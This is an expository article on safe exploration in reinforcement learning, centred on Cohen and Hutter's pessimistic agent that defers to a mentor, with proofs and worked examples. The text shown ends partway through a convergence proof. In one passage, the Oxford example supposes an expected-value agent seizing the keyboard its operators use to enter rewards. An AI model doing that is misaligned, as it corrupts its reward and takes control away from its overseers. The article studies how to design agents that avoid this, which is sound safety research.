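# When a cautious learning agent should defer to a mentor, and what its caution costs

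## Learning in a world where some mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs, called agents, that learn by acting and receiving rewards. An agent starts out ignorant of its surroundings and has to try actions to find out which ones earn reward. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from whatever it tries. A small line of work drops that assumption and studies agents that judge their own plans by the worst of several plausible models of the world, and that let a trusted mentor choose when the mentor looks likely to do better. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, defined one such agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, later obtained a similar caution by simpler means. Both designs are motivated by what goes wrong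 when an agent has to do all its exploring itself.

### Actions, rewards and value

An agent and its environment take turns. At each timestep $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and network messages, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks for success. The history $h_{<t}$ consists of all actions, observations and rewards before timestep $t$.

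A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. A world-model, $\nu$, is a hypothesis about the environment that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the whole history and the chosen action. The agent does not know the true environment, $\mu$.

An agent that runs forever cannot simply add up its rewards, because the sum may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies. The value of a policy $\pi$ in a world-model $\nu$ is then

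$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\left(\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi[r_t] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi[r_{t+1}] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi[r_{t+2}] + \dots\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi$ averages over all the futures that the policy and the world-model could produce together, starting from the history $h_{<t}$. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so that a reward of 1/2 at every step has value 1/2 whatever the discount. The discount also settles how far ahead the agent looks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight, and the agent is nearly indifferent to what comes after them.

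Since the agent does not know $\mu$, it spreads its bets. It starts with a prior probability $w(\nu)$ for each world-model in some countable set $\mathcal{M}$, and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k<t}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

A world-model gains probability to the extent that it predicted what happened. Suppose two models start at probability 1/2 each, and the agent then sees a reward that the first had given probability 0.9 and the second 0.3. The updated probabilities, called the posterior, are 0.75 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. Only observations and rewards count as evidence, because the agent learns nothing about the world from choosing an action until it sees the result.

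All of this assumes realizability, meaning that the true world $\mu$ is in $\mathcal{M}$ with a prior above zero. If $\mu$ is missing from $\mathcal{M}$, no amount of data will add it. Cohen and Hutter regard the assumption as innocuous when $\mathcal{M}$ contains essentially every world that a computer program could describe, which seems fair for an idealised agent. The assumption is harder to justify for an agent that someone might actually build, because its $\mathcal{M}$ will be far smaller.

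The best-known idealised agent is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents as a mathematical definition of general intelligence. Its prior covers all computable environments and favours simple ones. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves that environment's starting weight. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected value, averaged over all its world-models and weighted by the posterior. No agent earns more expected reward under the same prior, although, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, another agent may well beat it in a particular environment. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can run it, but it shows which difficulties, including exploration, remain when computing power is no obstacle.

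### Heaven or Hell

Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes a world where exploration does no lasting harm. The world has a limited number of states, the current state contains all the relevant information, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Theorists call this last property ergodicity. The agent can therefore return to the same state, try another action and compare the results. Atari games allow this because losing only restarts the game. Leike's contrasting example is a robot that drives off a cliff and learns nothing from it.

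In general environments, states do not repeat and the agent cannot reset. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot, which never returns to the same point in a conversation. If the world can depend on everything that has happened so far, its state is the whole history, which grows at every step. An agent therefore cannot follow a rule such as "do only what the mentor did in this state", because no earlier state matches the current one. The world may also change over time, so an action that was safe yesterday may not be safe today. Some situations are traps, from which the agent can never recover good reward.

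Hutter's "Heaven or Hell" problem is a minimal example of a mistake that cannot be undone. An agent can take action $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in one of two possible worlds. In the first world, starting with $\alpha$ brings reward 0 forever and starting with $\beta$ brings reward 1 forever. In the second world, the rewards are swapped. The first action fixes all later rewards, but the agent must choose it with no evidence about which world it is in. It learns which world it is in only after that choice, when it can no longer change its rewards.

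The natural measure of the damage is regret, which is the reward the best policy for that world would have collected minus the reward the agent collects. The expected regret over $m$ steps is as follows.

| First action | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | $m$ | 0 |
| $\beta$ | 0 | $m$ |
| Toss a fair coin | $m/2$ | $m/2$ |

Theorists call a class of problems learnable if some policy has regret that grows more slowly than $m$ in every world of the class, so that its average loss per step approaches zero. No policy in the table meets this standard. The coin-tosser, for example, loses half a million units of reward on average over a million steps in either world. If the only change were that the agent could choose again at every step, it could undo a first mistake. It would try $\alpha$, receive 0, switch to $\beta$, and lose one unit in all.

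Cleverer reasoning does not help either. Both actions have a worst-case value of 0 and, with equal prior probabilities, an expected value of 1/2. An agent with a lopsided prior would prefer one action, but only because somebody had built that preference into the prior. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that an agent cannot neglect any action it has not tried, because the action might lead to paradise, and cannot risk it either, because it might lead to disaster. They say a meaningful guarantee needs some further assumption. Researchers have mostly assumed that every error is recoverable, less often that the agent knows about the dangers in advance, and least often that it can get help.

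### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

There is another way out, which is to ask for less. Hutter suggested that one should not blame an agent too much for a single wrong decision that it had no information to avoid. Count it as one error, and judge every later decision from wherever the agent then stands. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, made a standard of this kind precise. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ of the class in question,

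$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $V_\nu^*$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from that history onwards. The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time go to zero, which leaves room for infinitely many bad mistakes, provided they take up a vanishing share of the agent's life.

Both terms in the formula start from the same history, so the standard is very forgiving. An agent that has entered hell still passes, because the best available reward there is 0. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this and thought it unavoidable. They also proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong version across all computable environments. In their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues built a randomised agent that does, as long as it does not keep becoming more farsighted. It explores more when it expects to learn more, and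 since there is only a finite amount to learn, its probability of exploring falls towards zero.

Some agents meet this low standard, but meeting it can destroy or incapacitate them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal value in the long run. They prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible once the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with some fixed minimum chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either it happens or the agent loses the power to cause it, which the paper calls incapacitation. The word sounds odd for a chess program but fits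 an agent that acts in the wider world. Almost anyone with a pen can seriously harm themselves, so an agent that cannot do so has lost much of its ability to act.

The main step in the proof is a lemma, called "Try Everything", that the agent must take every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up. To see why, suppose the action is pressing a red button, and the agent presses it in that kind of situation exactly $n$ times.

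1. Imagine a second world that behaves just like the true one, except that press number $n+1$ brings reward 1 forever.
2. The agent never makes that press. The two worlds therefore give it the same observations and rewards, and it behaves identically in both.
3. In the second world the best available value is 1 at every later opportunity. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, because the true world has no heaven and the agent is living through the same history.
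4. The gap between the best value and the agent's value therefore fails to close in the second world. But that world is computable too, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to close the gap there. This is a contradiction.

The argument works for every $n$, including zero, and for courses of action of any length. The theorem follows from this. If destruction stays accessible, some course of action has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing it each time the agent carries it out. The probability of surviving $N$ separate attempts is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and less than one in 20,000 after 1,000, and the lemma sets no limit on $N$. The same result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, provided the opportunities make up a positive share of their time.

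The theorem is about the limit and gives no time scale, so such an agent might run safely for a very long time. The proof also relies on worlds that no engineer would worry about, such as one where the thousandth press of a button leads to heaven. An agent that ruled out such worlds in advance would escape the argument, but someone would have to decide which worlds to rule out, and that requires knowledge of the environment, which the agent was supposed to do without. Dropping the no-heaven assumption is not an easy way out either. Designers could promise the agent near-maximal reward forever so that it may stop exploring, but as Cohen and colleagues observe, this amounts to freezing its policy. All the asymptotically optimal agents they know of try everything even when a heaven exists.

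An agent can also leave some things untried, as people do. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he never found out.

AIXI can end up in the same position. For example, suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while a risky one gives 0 until some unknown time $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the possibility that this time never comes, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, with a discount factor of 0.9. At first, there is a 1/4 chance that the risky action already gives 1. Trying it once, and returning to the safe action if it fails, is worth $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$. Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. If it tries the risky action at time 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" is now 102/103, and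 another attempt is worth at most $\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$. This is less than 0.5, so the agent returns to the safe action for good. If the risky action starts giving 1 at time 150, the agent will get only half the available reward from then on.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions but generally not the value of actions it does not take. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless consider its reluctance to explore reasonable, because exploration can do an agent irreversible harm. This reluctance does not guarantee safety, since whether AIXI avoids traps depends on its prior.

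### Letting someone else explore

An agent on its own therefore has no good policy for exploring a world with traps. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that in fully general environments it cannot guarantee its own safety and needs outside guidance. This guidance can come from a mentor, which is a human or a trusted policy that chooses the action whenever the agent asks. In Heaven or Hell, if the mentor knows which world this is, the agent defers once, arrives in heaven, and has zero regret without ever testing the other action.

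Leike points out that people get much of the knowledge a mentor needs from reflexes and upbringing, since some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them. A mentor only has to know something safe to do, which is easier than recognising danger in whatever the agent proposes, as an overseer who vetoes bad ideas must. Many dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a sensible person would never take them by accident, and might not see the danger if a machine suggested one. A reckless mentor defeats the purpose, because the mentor then does the exploring and the agent lives with the results.

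The agent's goal also changes to doing as well as its mentor, or better where it safely can, rather than finding the best policy. It could trivially meet that goal by deferring at every step, but then it would save the mentor no work. If it never defers, it is back to choosing blindly between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It therefore needs a rule for when to defer. In the 2020 paper on curiosity, the decision depends on how much the agent expects to learn by deferring. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent instead compares what the mentor might achieve with the worst that its own best plan might bring.

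## The pessimistic agent and its rule for deferring

Most of the behaviour of Cohen and Hutter's agent comes from judging its own policies and its mentor differently. At every timestep, it uses the worst plausible world-model to judge its own policies and a world-model drawn at random to judge its mentor.

### Judging a policy by its worst plausible world-model

Cohen and Hutter define the agent's own policy in four steps.

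1. Update the posterior and rank the world-models from most to least probable.
2. Go down the list, adding up the probabilities, and stop as soon as the total exceeds $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Call the resulting set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$.
3. Calculate the value of each policy in every world-model in the set, and keep the lowest figure. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
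4. Choose the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

In symbols, the pessimistic value of a policy $\pi$ at time $t$ is

$$\underline{V}_t(\pi) = \min\{V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) : \nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta\},$$

and the agent's policy is

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\underline{V}_t(\pi),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of deterministic policies. The agent takes only the first action of this policy, and repeats the whole calculation after the next observation.

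Raising the pessimism parameter $\beta$ can only add world-models to the set, so a policy's pessimistic value falls or stays the same. When $\beta$ is close to 0, the set usually contains only the most probable world-model, and the agent plans as if that model were true. Cohen and Hutter regard such an agent as similar to AIXI, although AIXI averages over all its world-models instead of relying on one. $\beta$ has to stay below 1, because an agent that included every conceivable world-model in its set could find, for any plan, a world in which the plan earns nothing. With $\beta$ below 1, the set is always finite, even when the agent starts with infinitely many world-models.

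The agent uses the posterior only to choose which world-models enter the set. Once included, a world-model with a probability of 0.03 can lower a policy's pessimistic value as much as one with a probability of 0.90.

In Cohen and Hutter's informal example, a computer in Oxford runs an advanced agent, and human operators type in its rewards. Two world-models fit everything the agent has seen. In the first, reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, and in the second, it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An expected-value maximiser that gives the second model enough weight has a reason to seize the keyboard, or at least to experiment with doing so. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set gives seizing the keyboard a low value, because the operators would not be satisfied and the first model therefore predicts low reward. Cohen and Hutter use this example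 to motivate pessimism and do not claim to have settled the matter.

The restriction to deterministic policies changes what the agent does. Cohen and Hutter justify it by saying that some deterministic policy is always optimal. This is true within any single world-model, but it can fail when the agent takes a minimum over several. In the Heaven or Hell problem, with both worlds in the set, each action has a pessimistic value of 0, while tossing a fair coin is worth 1/2 in either world. An agent that could randomise would therefore toss the coin, and end up in hell half the time. Other worst-case planning problems can also require randomisation to achieve the best worst-case value, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026). Cohen and Hutter's agent cannot randomise, so it finds that every available policy is worth 0, and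 its rule then requires it to ask the mentor.

Nobody could run the agent with a rich set of world-models. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to plan about 459 steps ahead. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are $8^{459}$ possible futures of that length, or more than $10^{414}$.

### When the agent hands over the choice

The agent also has hypotheses about its mentor. A mentor-model is a policy that the mentor might be following, and the agent gives each one a prior probability $w'(\pi)$. It updates these probabilities only on actions that the mentor chose:

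$$w'(\pi\mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w'(\pi)\prod_{k<t:\;q_k=1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k}),$$

where $q_k=1$ marks the timesteps at which the agent deferred. The agent's own actions reveal nothing about what the mentor would have done.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model $\hat\nu$ and one mentor-model $\hat\pi$ at random, each with its posterior probability. It then compares three numbers:

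- $X = V_{\hat\nu}^{\hat\pi}(h_{<t})$, the value of following the sampled mentor-model in the sampled world-model;
- $Y = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\underline{V}_t(\pi)$, the pessimistic value of the agent's own best policy;
- $Z$, a positive random number that the agent draws afresh each time, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.

The agent defers if $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$. When it defers, the mentor chooses only one action, and the agent runs the test again at the next step. $X$ still measures the value of following the mentor indefinitely, because the mentor's first action may bring reward only much later.

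Sampling makes the agent investigate unlikely possibilities that barely affect an average. Suppose the agent's own best policy has a pessimistic value of 0.6. The agent thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that following the mentor is worth 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance that it is worth 1. The average is 0.505, so an agent that compared averages would never ask, and might never discover that following the mentor was worth 1. Cohen and Hutter's agent draws the favourable hypothesis one time in a hundred, and then defers if $Z$ is below 0.4, which has probability 0.2. It therefore asks about once in 500 steps for as long as the possibility remains open. The method is a form of Thompson sampling, a technique from 1933 in which a learner acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior. The draw covers the whole posterior, so it can pick world-models too improbable to enter $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$.

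The noise $Z$ makes the agent more likely to defer when the possible gain is larger. If $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers 5 per cent of the time when the sampled value exceeds the pessimistic value by 0.1, and only 0.5 per cent of the time when the difference is 0.01. Without the noise, the agent would defer whenever $X$ was larger than $Y$, and it might keep asking forever over negligible differences. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero, and their proof uses the fact that $Z$ is always positive.

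$Z$ must also sometimes fall below any given positive number, however small, so that the agent occasionally tests even a slight advantage. And $Z$ must sometimes exceed 1. No value is higher than 1, so in those cases the agent acts for itself unless $Y$ is 0. This requirement ensures that the agent keeps getting chances to follow its own policy, which is the only way it can learn to predict that policy's results.

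Cohen and Hutter call the case $Y=0$ the zero condition. In this case, for every policy, some world-model in the set predicts no reward. All policies then tie under the formula for $\pi_t^\beta$, and an agent that broke the tie arbitrarily might pick a plan that a plausible world-model predicts would be catastrophic. Comparing $X$ with $Y+Z$ would not reliably prevent this, because with uniform noise the agent would defer at most half the time. The separate rule for $Y=0$ ensures that the agent always defers.

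An agent that stayed in the zero condition would be useless, so Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some fixed positive number, though its world-models may still predict a reward of 0. As the agent gathers evidence, its world-models come to predict the rewards of its actual behaviour correctly. The pessimistic value of that behaviour then approaches its true value, which is above zero. So, with probability 1, the zero condition occurs only finitely often, although the proof does not show how many times. Cohen and Hutter say that if the designers gave a reward of 0 anyway, the results about performance would fail but the results about safety would still hold.

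### A worked example

Suppose the agent runs a machine in a factory. It can follow the usual routine or try a scheme that runs the machine faster than anyone has before. The agent has three world-models. In $\nu_1$ and $\nu_3$ the scheme works very well, and in $\nu_2$ it wrecks the machine. The agent also has two mentor-models, one of a skilled operator and one of an ordinary one. The table gives the value of each policy in each world-model, with posterior probabilities in brackets.

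| Policy | $\nu_1$ (0.90) | $\nu_2$ (0.07) | $\nu_3$ (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Novel scheme | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Skilled operator (0.8) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary operator (0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With $\beta = 0.85$, the agent needs only $\nu_1$, whose probability of 0.90 exceeds $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.95$, it has to add $\nu_2$, which brings the total to 0.97. A mentor-model is a policy, so the agent can also imitate either operator. Its options have the following pessimistic values.

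| | $\beta = 0.85$ | $\beta = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| World-models in the set | $\nu_1$ | $\nu_1$, $\nu_2$ |
| Routine | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Novel scheme | 0.95 | 0 |
| Imitate the skilled operator | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Imitate the ordinary operator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent's own choice | Novel scheme | Routine |
| Chance of deferring | 0 | 3.7 per cent |

At $\beta = 0.85$, the agent takes the scheme. It never defers, because no mentor-model is worth more than 0.7 and $Y$ is 0.95. At $\beta = 0.95$, it prefers the routine, so $Y = 0.6$. It can now defer only if it draws the skilled operator together with $\nu_1$ or $\nu_3$, which makes $X$ equal to 0.7, and if $Z$ is also below 0.1. With $Z$ uniform between 0 and 2, the probability is

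$$0.93 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.0372,$$

or about once in 27 steps.

The agent thinks the skilled operator would earn 0.7, but it asks instead of imitating the operator because imitation has a pessimistic value of only 0.5 with $\nu_2$ in the set, lower than the routine's. If the world-models agreed on the value of every policy, $X$ could never exceed $Y$, since $Y$ would be the best that any policy could achieve. Outside the zero condition, then, the agent defers only because its world-models disagree, and it may defer even to a mentor who can do nothing that it cannot.

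World-models that fit the same evidence tend to make similar predictions about familiar courses of action and different predictions about untried ones. In a comment on Cohen and Hutter's summary of their paper, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that typical designs use a separate detector to recognise new situations. This agent gets a similar effect from its own uncertainty.

The agent learns about the mentor each time it defers. Suppose it defers and the operator takes an action that the skilled model gave probability 0.9 and the ordinary model gave 0.3. The probability of the skilled model then rises from 0.8 to 0.92, and the chance of deferring at the next step rises from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent, if nothing else changes.

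Evidence about the world can change the agent's behaviour much more abruptly. Suppose the agent, still following its routine with $\beta = 0.95$, takes a sensor reading that had probability 0.9 in $\nu_1$ and $\nu_3$ and 0.3 in $\nu_2$. The posterior probabilities become 0.944 for $\nu_1$, 0.031 for $\nu_3$ and 0.024 for $\nu_2$. The first two now add up to more than 0.95, so $\nu_2$ drops out of the set and the agent switches to the scheme, even though it still gives a 2.4 per cent chance to the world in which the scheme wrecks the machine. With $\beta = 0.98$ it would have kept to the routine. $\beta$ sets how plausible a danger must be before the agent considers it, regardless of how bad the danger is. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem therefore requires a $\beta$ high enough to keep the model that predicts the relevant danger in the set throughout the agent's life.

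The result also depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. Replacing $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ with a single world-model that mixes them in the proportion 90 to 7 would leave every expected value unchanged. But the mixed model would have a probability of 0.97, enough to fill the set by itself at $\beta = 0.95$, and the scheme would be worth 0.88 in it, so the agent would take the scheme. A pessimistic agent's choice can therefore depend on whether a danger appears as a separate hypothesis or as a small probability inside a larger one, while an expected-value maximiser's choice does not.

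### Caution about ignorance and caution about chance

Cohen and Hutter's agent averages over chance within each world-model and takes the worst case only across world-models. Turning down the scheme makes it risk-averse in ordinary speech, but not in the sense economists and engineers usually use, which is a dislike of gambles whose odds are known. Suppose all its world-models agree that a plan has an even chance of earning full reward forever or nothing forever. The plan is worth 1/2 in every world-model, so its pessimistic value is 1/2, and the agent prefers it to a guaranteed 0.45. A risk-averse agent in the technical sense might well take the 0.45. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, accordingly describes the approach as pessimism about epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.

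In 1994, Heger proposed an algorithm that maximises the worst possible return in a world whose probabilities are known. It values a plan by its worst possible outcome, even if the plan is almost certain to succeed. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments in which Gaskett found that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) includes an experiment that separates the two kinds of caution. An agent has to cross a grid, and the short route passes through cells where it may crash. Both versions of the agent are risk-averse, judging a route by the average of its worst outcomes. One version relies on a single best estimate of the crash probability and behaves unsafely while it has little experience of the hazard. The other considers every crash probability that fits the data reasonably well, and it avoids the short route before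 it has seen any crash. Once the crash probability is well known, both versions reject the shortcut as too risky. Cohen and Hutter's agent would also be cautious about an unfamiliar hazard, but once it knew the odds, it would take the shortcut if its average reward were higher.

$\beta$ also differs from a percentile. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) puts several approaches into a common form, in which one calculates a policy's value in each possible world and then summarises these values by their average, minimum, maximum or a percentile. A planner that uses a percentile might look for the highest value it can count on with 92 per cent confidence. In the factory example, it would choose the scheme, which is worth 0.95 with probability 0.93. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.92$ would choose the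 routine, because $\nu_1$ alone does not reach 0.92 and the agent must also include $\nu_2$, the next world-model on its list. The percentile planner may ignore whichever worlds are worst for the policy it is considering, as long as their total probability is small enough. Cohen and Hutter's agent must fix its list of world-models by plausibility before it considers any policy, so it is at least as cautious.

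### Robust planning

The formula for $\pi_t^\beta$ closely resembles one from the larger field of robust planning. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the standard definition. The planner knows the states, actions and rewards of its world, but it knows only that the probabilities of moving from one state to another lie in some uncertainty set. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case expected return over that set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats this as a game between the planner and an opponent who picks the probabilities. Cohen and Hutter likewise remark that their agent seems to believe it has an adversary.

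The pessimistic agent differs from robust planners mainly in where its set of possible worlds comes from. In the robust planning methods that Cohen and Hutter discuss, the planner starts from estimated probabilities and allows for some error. The estimates must be roughly right for every state and action, including those that lead to disaster. Cohen and Hutter object that somebody would have to visit every failure state to obtain such estimates, when the aim is to avoid those states. Their agent takes its set from a posterior, which it has from the start. The world-models in this set may disagree completely about anything the agent has not tried, and they need not describe a world in which states repeat. This makes the approach suitable for unfamiliar dangers, but it requires assuming that the true world is among the hypotheses.

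Researchers in robust planning have also studied whether the opponent must pick one world for the whole plan or may pick again at every step, a choice Cohen and Hutter do not discuss. Their formula uses one world-model for the whole plan, but the algorithm in their appendix takes a new minimum at every step, and the results can differ. Suppose only two steps matter, and they count equally. One world-model predicts a reward of 0 followed by 1, and the other predicts 1 followed by 0. Each gives an average of 1/2, so the formula's pessimistic value is 1/2. The algorithm uses the first model's prediction for the first step and the second model's for the second step, and gets 0. It can therefore be more pessimistic than the agent it is meant to approximate, but never less, so with the same beliefs it would defer at least as often.

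### The optimistic agent

The design that directly inspired Cohen and Hutter's agent is its mirror image. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that judges each policy by the best world-model in a finite set:

$$\pi^\circ = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\max_{\nu} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

Optimism is meant to make the agent explore. An earlier paper, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012), gives the simplest explanation of why this works. Its agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds in which nothing happens by chance. The agent picks the world where it could get the most reward and follows the best policy for that world until an observation contradicts it. It then crosses that world off and picks the best one remaining. If no contradiction ever comes, the agent receives all the reward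 it expected from the world it picked, which is at least as much as it could get in the true one. Each contradiction shortens the list, so there can be only a limited number of them. With ten worlds and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent falls more than 0.01 short of the best available value on at most 460 steps.

This guarantee is as forgiving as asymptotic optimality, and Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could meet such a standard by destroying itself. In the factory example, an optimist would try the scheme at once, since it is worth 0.95 in $\nu_1$. If $\nu_2$ were true, the agent would learn this only after wrecking the machine.

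Economists have long combined sets of probabilities with caution, notably in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theory. Sunehag and Hutter point out that their axioms for rational optimism can be reversed to describe rational pessimism. A pessimist accepts a bet only if it looks favourable under every probability distribution in the set, whereas an optimist needs only one. Sunehag and Hutter chose optimism because an agent that has to learn by acting must take some risks to get the experience it needs. A pessimist does not gather this experience by itself, so Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on its mentor for it.

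Sunehag and Hutter also suggest a compromise in which the agent first rules out every action that leads to disaster in some world on its list, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In Heaven or Hell this rules out both actions, and they concede that the agent would then have to reconsider both. In the same situation, Cohen and Hutter's agent meets the zero condition and asks its mentor.

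## Why the agent comes to match its mentor

An agent that judges its own plans this harshly might earn less than its mentor forever, or never stop asking for help. Cohen and Hutter state two results that would rule out both in the long run. The first, their Corollary 6, concerns performance:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\,\left(V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_{<t})\right) \ge 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

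where $\pi^\beta$ is the policy the agent follows when it chooses for itself and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. In words, for any margin, however small, there comes a time after which the agent never falls short of the mentor by more than that margin. According to Corollary 7, the probability of deferring, $\theta_t$, goes to 0 with probability 1.

Both results assume realizability, the positive floor on actual rewards, and a set of mentor-models that includes the mentor's true policy. They don't assume that the world is free of traps, that its states repeat, or that the mentor is any good, although a poor mentor sets a low standard. $\beta$ can be anything between 0 and 1. One step of the proof fails for some sets of world-models, as an example below shows, but the argument still explains how a pessimist can catch up with its mentor.

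### Agreement on the path the agent takes

The agent can judge its own behaviour correctly only if the world-models in its set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ correctly predict the results of that behaviour. Cohen and Hutter prove in Lemma 3 that, with probability 1, the largest difference between the probability a world-model gives to a future event and the event's true probability goes to 0. This maximum is over all world-models in the set and all future events. The proof has three main ingredients.

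Bad luck can lower the true world-model's posterior probability, but it has probability 0 of driving it to 0. This is because the expected value of the posterior's reciprocal stays constant. Suppose the truth and a rival model each start at 1/2, and the truth gives the next reward probability 0.9 while the rival gives it 0.3. The truth's posterior rises to 0.75 if the reward comes and falls to 0.125 if it does not. The reciprocals are 4/3 and 8, and their expected value is $0.9 \times \tfrac{4}{3} + 0.1 \times 8 = 2$, the same as the starting value. A positive quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value has probability 0 of growing without limit, so the posterior has probability 0 of shrinking to 0.

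Every other world-model either comes to agree with the truth about the future or loses all its probability, as Hutter proved in 2009.

With infinitely many world-models, this is not yet enough, because wrong models could keep entering the set one after another, each misleading the agent for a while before another replaced it. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the long-run posterior probabilities of all the models add up to 1, so no part of the total keeps shifting to new models forever. From some time on, the set therefore contains only models from a fixed, finite list, all of which come to agree with the truth.

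But the world-models agree only about the consequences of what the agent actually does, including its deferrals. In the factory example, all three correctly predict 0.6 for the routine, and an agent that stuck to the routine might never find out which was right about the scheme.

Lemma 4 extends the agreement to some other policies. If the agent keeps at least a fixed chance $c$ of acting as another policy would, its top models also come to agree about that policy's next $k$ steps. An error of size $\delta$ about those steps implies an error of at least $c^k\delta$ about the agent's actual behaviour. With $c = 0.01$ and $k = 3$, that is only a millionth of $\delta$. But errors about actual behaviour go to 0, and $c^k$ is fixed, so $\delta$ must go to 0 too.

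### How a lasting gap would close

Cohen and Hutter argue by contradiction. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the mentor's policy is worth at least 0.07 more than the agent's at infinitely many timesteps.

1. The agent always keeps some minimum chance of acting for itself, apart from a finite number of zero conditions. Its top world-models therefore come to predict the value of its own behaviour to within 0.01.
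2. The true world-model and the true mentor-model each keep some minimum posterior probability, so the agent goes on drawing them together. When it does so while the gap is open, the sampled value $X$ is clearly higher than $Y$, and the noise $Z$ is sometimes small enough for the agent to defer. The gap therefore keeps triggering deferrals, with at least a fixed probability.
3. The deferrals teach the agent what one step of the mentor's behaviour brings. Its top models come to agree on the value of following the mentor for one step and then returning to its own policy. If that step were the source of the mentor's advantage, this combination would have a higher pessimistic value than the agent's own policy, which is supposed to have the highest of all. The advantage must therefore come later.
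4. After that step, the gap is sometimes still open, so the agent sometimes defers again. Over time it sees many runs of two mentor steps, then of three, and so on. The same reasoning pushes the advantage beyond each of these lengths.
5. An advantage that begins $k$ steps from now can be worth at most $0.99^k$ today. After allowing for the prediction errors, the proof needs it to be worth at least 0.03. But $0.99^{349}$ is already less than 0.03, so the advantage cannot lie 349 or more steps ahead. It has nowhere left to be.

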